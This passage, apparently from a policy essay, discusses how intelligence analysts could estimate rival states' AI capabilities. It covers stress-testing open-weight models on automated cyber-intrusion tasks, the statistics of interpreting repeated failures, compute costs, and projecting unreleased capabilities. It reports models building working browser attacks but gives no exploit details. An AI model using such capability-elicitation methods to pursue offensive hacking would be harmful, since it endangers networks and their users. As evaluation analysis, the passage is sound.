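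Embedded evaluators provide better evidence than any of these, but only where a company lets them in. A foreign intelligence service could read METR's published conclusions about Anthropic, but it would learn more by stealing the unredacted notes. According to VandeHei, American intelligence officials feared that China would similarly steal the companies' work on encryption.

These few public cases can't show what intelligence services saw. A service might have intercepted messages about R1 before its release, or recruited someone at a laboratory, without leaving any public record. The cases are also mostly American, and the one Chinese company published its model's weights. Capabilities that a state kept secret are missing from the list, so the list probably makes discovery look easier than it is.

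### Testing a rival's open model

If a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model with a very large amount of inference compute and see what it can do. Analysts can therefore check for surprising capabilities in these models without any access to the developer. The developer doesn't learn of the test because it runs on the analysts' own machines.

The analyst needs tasks that can be checked automatically, such as intrusions into a simulated network, and preferably unpublished ones that the model can't have seen in training. Trying several harnesses and a range of budgets is worthwhile. One verified success is enough to show that the capability exists. In a test mentioned earlier, the open model GLM 5.3 gave this kind of result by building working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each.

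Failure is much harder to interpret. If n independent attempts at a task all fail, the highest success rate p still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

A rival making m attempts with the same model could then succeed at least once with a probability as high as

1 − e^(−3m/n).

| Analyst's attempts for each attempt by the rival | Highest chance of a rival success, if all the analyst's attempts fail |
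|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

An analyst who makes 1,000 attempts and fails every time has learned little about whether a rival who also makes 1,000 will succeed. To put an upper limit of 10% on the rival's chance of success, the analyst needs about 28,000 straight failures. These would cost about $2.4 million at AISI's price of roughly $85 for a simulated network attack of 100 million tokens, and would take around 17 hours on 34 racks running a model like Kimi K2.6. An intelligence service could afford this for a few important tasks, but not for every task it worries about.

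Analysts can reduce the cost of testing by measuring progress within a task. A model that completes 28 of an attack's 32 steps at the largest budget may be close to success, while one that always stops at step five probably has a problem that more attempts won't solve. Results on many easier tasks can also suggest how quickly success rates fall as tasks get harder.

The results apply only to the version tested. A state can train the published model further on secret data about software flaws, give it better tools or let it work alongside human specialists. The analyst can try similar improvements but can't be sure of matching the state's, so the results are only a lower bound on what the state's version can do.

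Outsiders can't run the test at all on unreleased models. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, Anthropic's lattice papers and the December weaknesses all came from models whose weights outsiders couldn't download. Even with R1, analysts couldn't run the full model themselves until two months after the preview.

Outsiders could test each of a developer's new releases to measure how quickly its models improve. They could then project that trend forward, assuming a typical delay between finishing a model and releasing it, to estimate what the developer already has in-house. This would work best for a company that releases every model on a regular schedule, and worst for a secret project that releases none.
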